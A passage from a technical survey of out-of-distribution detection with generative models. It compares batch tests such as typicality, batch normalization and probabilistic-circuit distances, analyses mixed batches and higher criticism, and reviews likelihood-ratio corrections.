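| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

The two-sample test succeeds on CelebA against CIFAR-10, where the typicality test fails because the average likelihoods nearly match, but it does much worse than the typicality test on CIFAR-10 against LSUN. Larger batches do not fix the one-sample test, because averaging makes a wrong ranking more consistent. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the test's AUROC fell from 0.10 with batches of five to 0.01 with batches of ten.

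Jiang and colleagues also ran the two-sample test on raw pixels, without a flow. With batches of ten, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.99 in Glow's latent space. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.62 on pixels and 0.99 in the latent space. The flow therefore helps much more for some choices of training and OOD data than for others.

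Two features of the experiments make the results look better than a user should expect. First, Jiang and colleagues picked the training epoch at which the two-sample test performed best in validation (epoch 2 for Glow on CIFAR-10 and epoch 200 on SVHN). Measuring detection performance normally requires OOD examples, which a user may not have. Second, they score the tests only by AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Neither metric requires a threshold, but a user would have to set one, for example by scoring held-out batches of the same size. Every batch they tested also came from a single dataset.

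### Batch normalization as a detector

Batch normalization is a common network layer that rescales each internal value to have a standard mean and variance. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, and afterwards it normally uses stored values that summarize the training set. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, computed likelihoods both ways, in bits per dimension, with RealNVP, a flow that predates Glow.

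| Trained on | Test images | Stored statistics | Batch's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

With the batch's own statistics, the surprisal of a house number rises by about 18,000 nats, while that of a CIFAR-10 photograph hardly changes. Song and colleagues explain the effect with a flow on two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that outputs

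$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2 + \frac{x_1 - \mathbb{E}[x_1]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x_1]}}.$$

In the training data, $x_1$ is close to either −1 or 1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_2$ is always 0. In the OOD data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so its variance is only 1/12. With the stored statistics, $z_2$ equals $x_1$ and stays near zero, where the Gaussian density is high, so the average log-likelihood is −1.92. With the batch's own statistics, the layer multiplies $x_1$ by $\sqrt{12}$, which pushes $z_2$ away from zero and lowers the average log-likelihood to −2.38.

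The training data score −2.84 either way, so the OOD data remain more likely even after the drop. The test detects them by the change in their likelihood. The likelihood can also rise, because a source with too much variance becomes more likely when the layer shrinks it. But if $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, its mean and variance match those of the training data and the likelihood doesn't change. A deep network normalizes at many layers, so a source would have to match many means and variances at once to escape detection.

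To turn this into a test, Song and colleagues evaluate each input in two batches of 64. Inputs from the test set make up 10% of one batch and 90% of the other, and training images fill the rest. The score is the absolute change in the input's log-likelihood between the two batches, averaged over random choices of the other inputs. They then rank this score among those of training images. A threshold at the 99th percentile wrongly flags about 1% of training images.

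With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.00 against SVHN and 0.98 against ImageNet. With PixelCNN++, it was 0.99 against SVHN and 0.89 against ImageNet. These scores are for single inputs, but each OOD input was scored alongside dozens of others from the same dataset. The method also needs a model with batch normalization, so it can't be used with the standard Glow.

An appendix comes close to a trial with mixed batches. Song and colleagues compared the likelihood under stored statistics with the likelihood in a batch where only some of the images came from the test set. These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

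| Model | OOD data | 15% test images | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | SVHN | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP | ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| PixelCNN++ | ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

They conclude that the method remains reliable when OOD inputs are a small part of the test data. The results at 15%, or about ten images in 64, are too weak to support this, except perhaps for RealNVP on SVHN. The experiment also differs from an unsorted stream because the other images in each batch were known training images, and every input being scored came from a single dataset. In a stream, nobody knows which inputs are in-distribution, and those inputs need scores too. A later section covers using batch normalization to score the members of a mixed batch.

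### Combining typicality with the score test

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, keep the typicality test and add a second one, Rao's score test. This uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$. Training stops improving the likelihood when the gradients of the training inputs average to about zero. If the gradients of a new batch have a clearly non-zero average, then changing the parameters would make the model fit that batch better, which suggests that the batch comes from another distribution. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the standard form of the statistic is

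$$S = \frac1M\, g^\top I^{-1} g, \qquad g = \sum_{m=1}^M \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_m),$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance of the gradient for a single input under the model.

The score test easily detects the Gaussian source that both typicality and random projections miss, provided that the model has a separate variance parameter for each of the 3,072 coordinates. With batches of ten, $S$ averages 7,680 for the OOD source and 3,072 for in-distribution data, where its standard deviation is about 99. But if all coordinates share a single variance parameter, the gradient is the difference between the entropy and the surprisal, up to sign, and the score test adds nothing to typicality. The sources it can detect therefore depend on how the model is parameterized. For a network with millions of parameters, the full matrix $I$ is too large to invert, so any practical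 version of the test has to approximate it.

Bergamin and colleagues combine the tests with Fisher's method. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme for in-distribution data. If the two p-values are independent, $-2(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2)$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom for in-distribution data. Two p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017, so two weak results produce a stronger one. But p-values of 0.01 and 0.5 combine to 0.03, so an uninformative test weakens a clear result from the other. Two tests computed from the same inputs and model may be correlated, in which case it is safer to set the threshold using held-out batches.

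Bergamin and colleagues test whether a set of new inputs all come from the training distribution or all from a different one, so they too assume a pure batch. They report that their combined test is more accurate overall and can compete with detectors designed for one type of model. It works with any differentiable generative model and makes no assumptions about the OOD data.

### Partial likelihoods in a probabilistic circuit

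A probabilistic circuit is a generative model built from simple distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply distributions over separate sets of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same set. Each node therefore represents a proper distribution over some of the variables, and the root's distribution covers all of them.

The test that Bhumika K and colleagues published in August 2026 uses these partial likelihoods. For each input, it records a vector $L(x)$ of the likelihoods at selected nodes. It then averages these vectors over the batch and measures the Euclidean distance from the average to the mean vector $\mu_P$ that the circuit predicts. Because the entries are probabilities and not logarithms, nodes that cover many variables usually have tiny values and add little to the distance. The test therefore probably depends mostly on nodes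 that cover a few variables.

The threshold needs no held-out data. If $\Sigma_P$ is the covariance matrix of $L(x)$ under the circuit, the test flags a batch of size $M$ when the distance exceeds

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P)}{M} + \frac{z}{M}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^2)}},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The first term is the expected squared distance for in-distribution batches, and the second allows for its random variation. For circuits with a suitable structure, $\mu_P$ and both traces can be calculated exactly, once, after training. This is slow for large circuits, but each new input then takes only a single pass. The method currently handles only discrete variables.

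Bhumika K and colleagues trained circuits on one class at a time from five tabular datasets and treated the other classes as OOD. The table gives average power and the false-alarm rate (target 5%) on real held-out data.

| Batch size | Power, circuit distance | Power, typicality | False alarms, circuit distance | False alarms, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 35% | 7% | 5% |
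| 100 | 99% | 61% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85% | 18% | 75% |

The comparison puts the typicality test at a disadvantage. The test normally estimates the entropy from the whole training set, but here it used only as many samples from the circuit as there were inputs in the batch. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distributions with a kernel, had the same limit on samples, but its power was still close to that of the circuit distance, at 68% for batches of 10 and 98% for batches of 100.

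False alarms rise with batch size because the threshold $\tau$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, while any error in the circuit's mean vector stays the same. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the false-alarm rate for batches of 1,000 was 18%. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, where the circuit fits less well, it was 82%. A threshold set on held-out batches would account for this error, but the test would lose the convenience of not needing held-out data.

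Adding more nodes also made the test worse in one experiment. With batches of 50, adding product nodes to the single-variable and sum nodes lowered its power from 84% to 62%. For one choice of nodes, the same experiment gives a power of 37% at a batch size of 10, while the main results give 72%, and the main text does not explain the difference.

Since the squared distance is a sum over nodes, its terms also show which variables changed. When a circuit trained on zeros received a batch of eights, the largest contributions came from the centre of the image, where an eight has an extra stroke. An operator can see from this which part of the images to inspect, but not which images in the batch are OOD.

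### Comparison of the tests

The batch sizes below are a rough guide, because each test used different data and a different measure of success.

| Test | Statistic | Cost | Smallest useful batch | Training data needed at test time | Mixed batches tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support measure machine | Average kernel similarity to training groups | Grows with the square of group size | Hundreds in the topic and Higgs trials | Yes, example groups | Yes, Higgs events among background |
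| Random projections, two-sample | Average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in latent space | One pass through the flow, plus cheap projections | 5 to 10 | Yes, projected latent vectors | No |
| Batch normalization | Change in likelihood when batch statistics change | Many passes with different companions | About 10 test images in a batch of 64 for the easiest pair, 20 or more for others | Yes, images to fill the batch | Partly, diluted with known training images |
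| Typicality and score test | Fisher combination of two p-values | One gradient per input | Defined for a single input | Only stored summaries | Set-up assumes one source |
| Circuit distance | Distance between mean vectors of partial likelihoods | One pass per input, after a slow one-time calculation | About 10 for small digits, 50 to 100 for tabular data | No | No |

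## What happens when in- and out-of-distribution inputs share a batch

Researchers have evaluated almost every test described so far on pure batches. To work out how the same tests behave on an unsorted stream, suppose that each input is OOD with probability $\pi$, independently of the others. The inputs in a batch are then independent draws from the mixture

$$R = (1-\pi)P + \pi Q.$$

*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) defines the OOD detection problem this way, with an unknown mixing share. This setting is difficult for a batch test because $R$ may be much closer to $P$ than $Q$ is.

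### The shift in the average

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean surprisal of $Q$ and that of $P$. The mean surprisal of the mixture differs from that of $P$ by only $\pi\Delta$. The noise in a batch average falls as $1/\sqrt M$, so keeping the same ratio of shift to noise requires a batch $1/\pi^2$ times as large. If single surprisals have standard deviation $s$, a two-sided test with 1% false alarms reaches 80% power at about

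$$M \approx \left(\frac{(2.58 + 0.84)\,s}{\pi\Delta}\right)^2.$$

In the earlier Gaussian example, a 2% loss of contrast shifts the mean by 61 nats, and $s$ is 39 nats.

| OOD fraction | Batch size needed | OOD inputs in that batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 490 | 49 |
| 1% | 49,000 | 490 |

The number of OOD inputs needed also rises, because there is more ordinary variation to detect them against. With a batch of ten, the test flags this source 99% of the time when every input is OOD and about 3% of the time when $\pi$ is 10%.

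These figures assume that batch averages are roughly normal, that the inputs are independent, and that a mixed batch is no more spread out than an in-distribution one. The last assumption is slightly wrong. The variance of the mixture is

$$(1-\pi)s_P^2 + \pi s_Q^2 + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2,$$

where $s_P$ and $s_Q$ are the standard deviations under $P$ and $Q$. At $\pi = 10\%$ this raises the standard deviation from 39 to 43 nats and the batch size from 490 to about 510.

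A more serious assumption is that the tester knows the in-distribution mean exactly. In practice, the tester estimates it from held-out data, and the error in that estimate does not shrink as the test batch grows. With 5,000 held-out inputs, the test in this example cannot reach 80% power for OOD fractions below about 3%, however large the batch is.

The overfitting gap also matters more for mixed batches. Under the 2018 Glow trained on CIFAR-10, held-out photographs average about 166 nats above the training images, and images of house numbers average about 2,289 nats below the held-out photographs. If a tenth of a batch is house numbers, its expected average is 229 nats below the held-out value, or 63 nats below the training value. The batch therefore looks more typical than a clean one, whose expected average is 166 nats above the training value. A typicality test centred on the training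 average will practically never flag a mixed batch, however large, unless house numbers make up more than about 14.5% of it. Centring the test on held-out data avoids this problem, but by the formula above, the test then needs at least 320 images at $\pi = 10\%$.

### Cancellation

A stream may contain several kinds of OOD input. If a share $\lambda$ of them comes from $Q_1$ and the rest from $Q_2$, with shifts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the average moves by

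$$\pi\big(\lambda\Delta_1 + (1-\lambda)\Delta_2\big),$$

which is zero whenever the two kinds offset each other.

In the Gaussian example, suppose one input in a batch of ten is replaced with a draw at half the usual contrast. Its surprisal is 1,152 nats too low, which lowers the batch average by 115 nats, and the test flags the batch. If a second input is then replaced with a draw at 1.32 times the usual contrast, its surprisal is 1,152 nats too high and cancels the first deviation. The average returns to normal, and the test flags the batch only about 1.5% of the time, even though the batch now contains two OOD inputs.

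Real models can produce shifts in both directions. The Glow model that Choi, Jang and Alemi trained on CIFAR-10 usually assigned lower likelihoods to shrunken ImageNet images than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and higher likelihoods to house numbers. In a stream with both, the ImageNet images would raise the average surprisal while the house numbers lowered it.

Cancellation hides the altered inputs in the average surprisal but not in the individual surprisals. In the batch of ten, the standard deviation of the surprisals is about 540 nats instead of the usual 39, and each altered input lies 29 of the usual standard deviations from the mean. A test of the spread or the largest deviation would easily flag the batch.

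### The entropy of a mixed batch

Mixing also changes what an estimate of the batch's entropy refers to. Let $B$ be the hidden label that says whether an input $X$ came from $P$ or $Q$. For someone who knows the label, the remaining uncertainty about $X$ is $(1-\pi)H[P] + \pi H[Q]$ on average. Without the label, the entropy is higher by the mutual information $I(X;B)$, which is the amount that the input reveals about its label:

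$$H[R] = (1-\pi)H[P] + \pi H[Q] + I(X;B).$$

The mutual information is between zero and the entropy of the label, $-\pi\ln\pi-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$. This entropy is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and is 0.33 nats when $\pi$ is 10%. So for images with thousands of nats of entropy, $H[R]$ is almost equal to the weighted average of the two entropies.

An estimate from the batch therefore gives neither $H[P]$ nor $H[Q]$. In the Gaussian example, $P$ has an entropy of 4,359 nats, and the source at half contrast has 2,129 nats less. If that source supplies 10% of the inputs, the batch's entropy is about 4,146 nats. A single source with slightly reduced contrast could have the same entropy.

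The divergence shrinks too. Suppose for simplicity that the model is exact. Subtracting $H[R]$ from the average surprisal of the mixture gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P) = \pi\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - I(X;B) \;\le\; \pi\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

At $\pi = 10\%$, the divergence falls from 977 nats to about 97 for the half-contrast source, which is still very large, and from 1.2 nats to at most 0.12 for the source with a 2% loss of contrast. So when $Q$ is easy to tell from $P$, the divergence falls only in proportion to $\pi$. A test that could measure this divergence would lose much less from mixing than one that monitors the average.

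Practical estimators do not measure it well, because they assume that the batch has a single simple shape. Consider the source that the typicality test cannot detect, with variance 1.5 in half of the coordinates and 0.5 in the other half. Its divergence is 221 nats, and a 10% share of it leaves a true divergence of about 22 nats. But the pooled variances are only 1.05 and 0.95, so an estimator that fits a Gaussian with independent coordinates reports

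$$768 \times \big(-\ln(1.05 \times 0.95)\big) \approx 1.9 \text{ nats}$$

before sampling bias. Fitting one Gaussian to two populations has reduced the signal by a factor of more than 100, close to $1/\pi^2$. The method is still useful here, since a batch of fewer than 100 inputs is enough at $\pi = 10\%$. At 1%, however, it takes about 9,000.

The fitted Gaussian also fails on the earlier cancellation example. When 80% of the inputs are ordinary, 10% have low contrast and 10% have high contrast, the pooled variance is $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 1.75 = 1$. As the batch grows, the estimated divergence goes to zero, although the true value is about 126 nats. KLODS also fits a single Gaussian, so it can fail in the same way.

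### Sparse mixtures and higher criticism

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how to detect contamination in a small share of a sample. Yuri Ingster found the limits of detection, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, found a practical test that reaches them. They consider $M$ independent scores that are all standard normal if the sample is uncontaminated. Otherwise, a fraction $\pi$ of them has mean $\mu$ instead of zero. For OOD detection, a score could be an input's surprisal, measured in standard deviations from the in-distribution mean, with the sign chosen so that OOD inputs score higher.

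To study large $M$, they write the fraction and the shift as

$$\pi = M^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\ln M},$$

so $\beta$ measures rarity and $r$ measures strength. In a batch of 10,000, $\beta = 1/2$ means 100 OOD inputs and $\beta = 3/4$ means 10. The average moves by $\sqrt M\,\pi\mu = M^{1/2-\beta}\mu$ standard errors, which goes to zero when $\beta$ is above $1/2$. For $\beta$ between $1/2$ and 1, detection is possible only if $r$ exceeds

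$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases}\beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1.\end{cases}$$

Above this detection boundary, the best test's error rates go to zero as $M$ grows. Below it, even a test designed with full knowledge of $\pi$ and $\mu$ does no better than guessing in the limit.

Which statistic reaches the boundary depends on how rare the OOD inputs are:

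- When $\beta$ is below $1/2$, OOD inputs are common enough to move the average.
- When $\beta$ is at least $3/4$, the largest score is enough. The OOD inputs are few, so they can be detectable only if some of them stand out individually.
- In between, OOD inputs can be too rare to move the average and too weak to produce the largest score, but still numerous enough to thicken the tail.

Higher criticism looks for that thickening. The name comes from John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher who ran 250 significance tests and was pleased that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the expected number, in standard errors, which here gives −0.43. Donoho and Jin take the largest such excess over many significance levels:

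1. For each input, compute a p-value, the probability that an in-distribution input would have a score at least as extreme.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(M)}$.
3. Compute

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{1\le i\le M/2}\; \sqrt M\,\frac{i/M - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

and flag the batch if it exceeds a threshold.

This works throughout the detectable region without knowing $\pi$ or $\mu$, but Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails asymptotically for every $\beta$ above $1/2$ in this model. When $r$ is below $1/4$, the most informative place to count is near $2\mu$ rather than $\mu$, because OOD scores are rare there but in-distribution scores are much rarer.

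One simulation in the 2004 paper used a million scores, 1,000 of which had a mean of 2.04. Higher criticism separated contaminated from clean samples well. Under normal approximations, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a one-sided test of the average would detect this contamination about 39% of the time and a test of the largest score about 17%. The number of scores above 3.5 is enough on its own to push higher criticism past its threshold more than 70% of the time.

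The statistic can be erratic because the smallest p-value, which may come from one very extreme in-distribution input, can dominate it. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, recommend ignoring p-values below $1/M$. In their simulations with 1,000 scores, this lowered the threshold for 1% false alarms from 10.08 to 3.95, and the threshold hardly changed with larger samples. A rival statistic by Berk and Jones reaches the same boundary. The review in *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) says it appears to do better in finite samples, while the 2004 paper argues that higher criticism is better in important ways.

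How much this helps OOD detection depends on how far the OOD inputs stand out. The 2% loss of contrast shifts surprisal by only 1.55 standard deviations. At $\pi = 1\%$, detection by counting the inputs more than 2.2 standard deviations below the mean would need a batch of about 30,000, compared with 49,000 for the average. But that count relies on already knowing the best threshold. Higher criticism has to search for it, which raises the critical value to about 4 and cancels the advantage.

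The half-contrast source is easier to detect because its inputs lie 29 standard deviations from the mean. At $\pi = 0.1\%$, the average needs a batch of about 16,000 to reach 80% power. The largest deviation needs only about 1,600, which is just large enough for 80% of batches to contain an OOD input. When inputs stand out this clearly, the batch size needed with the largest deviation grows as $1/\pi$ rather than $1/\pi^2$.

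The largest deviation works less well on real image likelihoods. In the 2026 flow results described earlier, the most extreme likelihoods in the comparison with SVHN belonged to ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so looking at the extremes would find the wrong images. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2012) extend the theory beyond normal scores. They show that the detection limit depends on the likelihood ratio between the contaminating and background distributions at a suitable quantile of the background, and that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. Higher criticism searches up to the median p-value, so it could still detect an excess of SVHN house numbers among moderately likely images.

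All of this assumes that the p-values are right. As *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out, higher criticism was designed for a known null distribution, and even Cai and Wu's more general treatment keeps that assumption. An OOD detector has to estimate the distribution of in-distribution surprisal from held-out data. With 5,000 held-out inputs, it has only about five examples to estimate where the most extreme 0.1% begins. Higher criticism often relies on the far tail, so errors there could cause false alarms on every large batch.

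### Experiments that vary the affected share

The best-known experiment on partly affected batches, in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), compared ways of detecting a change in incoming data on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without using a generative model. The best method passed each image through an ordinary classifier and recorded the probability it gave to each class. It then compared these probabilities with those for held-out images, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class and correcting for the number of tests.

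The experiments applied ten kinds of change to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The changes included added noise, rotation and removal of one digit or object class. The table gives the share of changes that the method detected at a 5% significance level.

| Affected share | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
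| 50% | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Some entries in the table closely fit the $1/\pi^2$ law, which predicts that halving the affected share requires four times as many images for the same detection rate. The rate is 0.60 for 200 images with 50% affected and 0.61 for 50 images with all affected. Other entries fit badly. A batch of 1,000 with 10% affected should match a pure batch of 10, but its detection rate is 0.54, compared with 0.26 for the pure batch. The law describes a single average that shifts by a fixed amount, while the table's rates pool strong and weak changes and come from a test that compares whole distributions.

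The 10% row also makes partly affected batches look easier to detect than they are. Two of the ten kinds of change alter much more than 10% of the data at every setting. One always rotates, shifts or zooms half of the images, and the other always restricts the batch to a single class. If all ten kinds count equally, these two account for at least two thirds of the detections at 50 images. The other eight would then average a detection rate of at most about 10%, against a false-alarm rate of 5%.

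Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outlier detection might suit the 10% case better. They also say that their framework cannot identify individual inputs as OOD, because it detects changes in the data as a whole.

If a batch is large enough for a test to detect a 1% share of OOD inputs, the test will also detect harmless differences, and its alarm does not distinguish the two. The same tests reported a shift between the official MNIST training and test images, which are supposed to come from one distribution. The cause was a slight difference in how people had written the digit 6, which did not harm the classifier.

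Dilution also weakens batch normalization tests, but in a different way. Song and colleagues note that as the share of test images in a batch falls, the batch's statistics approach those of the training images. The likelihood then approaches the ordinary likelihood, so the change their method relies on disappears. This fits the drop in their AUROCs at low shares described earlier.

The most recent experiment tested classifiers that update themselves on each incoming batch, a technique called test-time adaptation. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) criticize earlier work as unrealistic because it gives every batch the same OOD share. They tested shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, then streams in which one, two or three OOD-only batches followed each batch of familiar classes. They used corrupted images from ImageNet classes and from classes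 outside ImageNet.

They conclude that the methods are highly sensitive to mixed batches and largely insensitive to unmixed ones. But the two settings did not cover the same range of OOD shares. With unmixed batches, one OOD-only batch per familiar batch makes 50% of all inputs OOD, and three make 75% OOD. The next table compares four of the adaptation methods by their accuracy on the familiar classes (in %) at equal overall OOD shares.

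| Method | 50%, mixed | 50%, separate batches | 75%, mixed | 75%, separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| UniEnt | 35.5 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
| OSTTA | 38.3 | 37.8 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| SAR with batch normalization | 26.3 | 13.9 | 18.4 | 19.2 |

In this comparison, mixing makes little difference to three of the methods, but SAR does much worse with separate batches at 50%. The total amount of OOD data seems to matter more than how it is arranged. The experiment provides little evidence about detection because every adapted model had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.54.

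Li and Shelhamer's finding that the type of normalization matters is better supported. As the OOD share rose from 25% to 75%, the accuracy of SAR fell from 29.6% to 18.4% in a network with batch normalization, but stayed between 53.7% and 55.6% in a vision transformer with layer normalization, which normalizes each input separately. The architectures differ in other ways too, but batch normalization does let OOD inputs change how the network processes in-distribution inputs in the same batch.

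### What a verdict on the whole batch is worth

Even when an alarm correctly flags a mixed batch, the operator must still either discard good inputs or let OOD ones through. If the OOD share is steady, the operator faces the same choice with the next batch, so the alarm doesn't help to decide which inputs to trust.

The Gaussian example with a 2% loss of contrast lets us compare batch scoring directly with scoring inputs one at a time. Each input's score is the average surprisal of its batch, and a low score suggests OOD data. The table gives the per-input AUROC, which measures how well this score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

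| Batch size | Pure batches | Unsorted stream, 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.63 |
| 50 | over 0.999 | 0.56 |

Averaging entropy over a batch makes detection nearly perfect when the batch is pure, because its inputs are either all in-distribution or all OOD. In an unsorted stream, the other inputs in the batch have the same distribution whether the input being scored is in-distribution or OOD, so including them only adds noise. Detection therefore gets closer to chance as the batch grows.

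A pure-batch benchmark therefore overstates performance in two ways. It measures the full shift $\Delta$, whereas a stream would produce only $\pi\Delta$, and the detector's score includes the benefit of sorting done by the experimenter. A high AUROC at $M = 10$ does not show that batching is better than scoring each input on its own. In the table, a system that used batches of ten because of the pure-batch result would have done better without batching.

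Unless OOD inputs arrive in long runs, a realistic benchmark would have to mix the datasets before dividing them into batches, repeat the test at several values of $\pi$, and report errors on inputs separately from errors on batches.

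## Scoring each input on its own

A score that depends on one input alone stays the same whether the rest of the stream is clean or mostly OOD. But entropy can still distort such a score, and a single input gives no direct estimate of $H[Q]$. Some methods therefore replace $H[Q]$ with a quantity they can compute from one input. Others divide the input into many parts and treat them as the batch.

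### Likelihood ratios

The ideal correction would subtract $-\log q(x)$, the input's surprisal under its own source, which averages to $H[Q]$. Since nobody knows $q$, a likelihood ratio uses a second model $R$ with density $r$, called the reference, and scores each input by $\log p_\theta(x) - \log r(x)$. A low ratio suggests OOD data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply the decomposition of average surprisal to both models:

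$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) - H[Q] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|R) + H[Q] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|R) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta).$$

The entropy cancels, but the reference brings in a divergence of its own. Writing the same expression for $P$ and comparing the two shows that OOD inputs get the lower ratio on average exactly when

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_\theta) \;>\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|R) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|R).$$

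In other words, moving from $P$ to $Q$ must worsen the model's fit more than the reference's. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, it is enough that the model fits $P$ well and the reference fits $Q$ about as well as it fits $P$, or better.

The cancellation holds only on average, but a ratio can also reduce the spread of scores within a dataset. Suppose surprisals under the model and the reference each have a standard deviation of 1,200 nats, and their correlation is 0.95 because cluttered images have high surprisal under both. The standard deviation of the ratio is about 380 nats.

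Published methods differ mainly in their choice of reference:

- Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a background model on randomly perturbed in-distribution data. The aim is to cancel the part of the likelihood that comes from the background.
- Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. The file size in bits takes the place of $-\log_2 r(x)$.
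- Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) train a second flow on a general collection of 80 million small images.

The Gaussian example shows how much the choice of reference matters. Here $P$ and the model are both the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the reference is a Gaussian with variance 1.5, roughly what a model would learn from in-distribution data with added noise. The log-ratio then averages 111 nats for in-distribution data and 495 nats for images with half the usual contrast, so the OOD images score as more in-distribution than the in-distribution data. A better reference would first encode each image's contrast, which takes a few nats, and then use a Gaussian with that contrast. The average would then be near zero for in-distribution data and about −970 nats for the half-contrast images. Compressors also adapt to each image, which is an advantage over a fixed background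 model.

In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-ran the background ratio and the compression correction with a VAE. Kamkari and colleagues, and Kim and Yoon, re-ran them with flows. The table gives AUROCs for the best-known pair of datasets in both directions.

| Model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: likelihood | Background ratio | Compression | SVHN vs CIFAR-10: likelihood | Background ratio | Compression |
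|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.771 |
| Residual flow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.991 |
| Glow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.081 | 0.848 | 0.872 | 0.992 | 0.108 | 0.527 |
| VAE (Li and colleagues) | 0.249 | 0.298 | 0.757 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.993 |

Compression helps consistently when the model is trained on CIFAR-10, while the background ratio ranges from 0.298 to 0.851. When the training data is SVHN, the plain likelihood is almost perfect, and both corrections make it worse with every model. Kamkari and colleagues conclude that these methods overfit to the cases where the likelihood fails. The condition on the reference suggests why, since a background model trained on noisy house numbers probably fits photographs badly, and subtracting its log-likelihood can then raise the photographs' scores too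 much.

The compression correction fails in other cases. Wang and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the corrected score had an AUROC of only 0.39 against CIFAR-10. In their test on synthetic images, where the OOD images were slightly harder to compress than the in-distribution ones, the correction failed completely with an autoregressive model.

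### Resultant

Li and colleagues designed their score, Resultant, to never do worse than the plain likelihood. It makes two changes to a VAE's likelihood, which is a reconstruction term minus a penalty for how far the image's latent code lies from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. After training, the first change replaces this prior with a distribution fitted to the latent codes of the training images, so the penalty measures distance from real in-distribution codes.

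The second change adds a complexity term. Singular value decomposition approximates an image as a sum of simple patterns, and a more complex image needs more of them. If an image needs $n$ patterns to reach a set accuracy, and $n_0$ is a reference number chosen from the in-distribution data, its complexity score is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n/n_0, & n < n_0,\\ 2 - n/n_0, & n \ge n_0.\end{cases}$$

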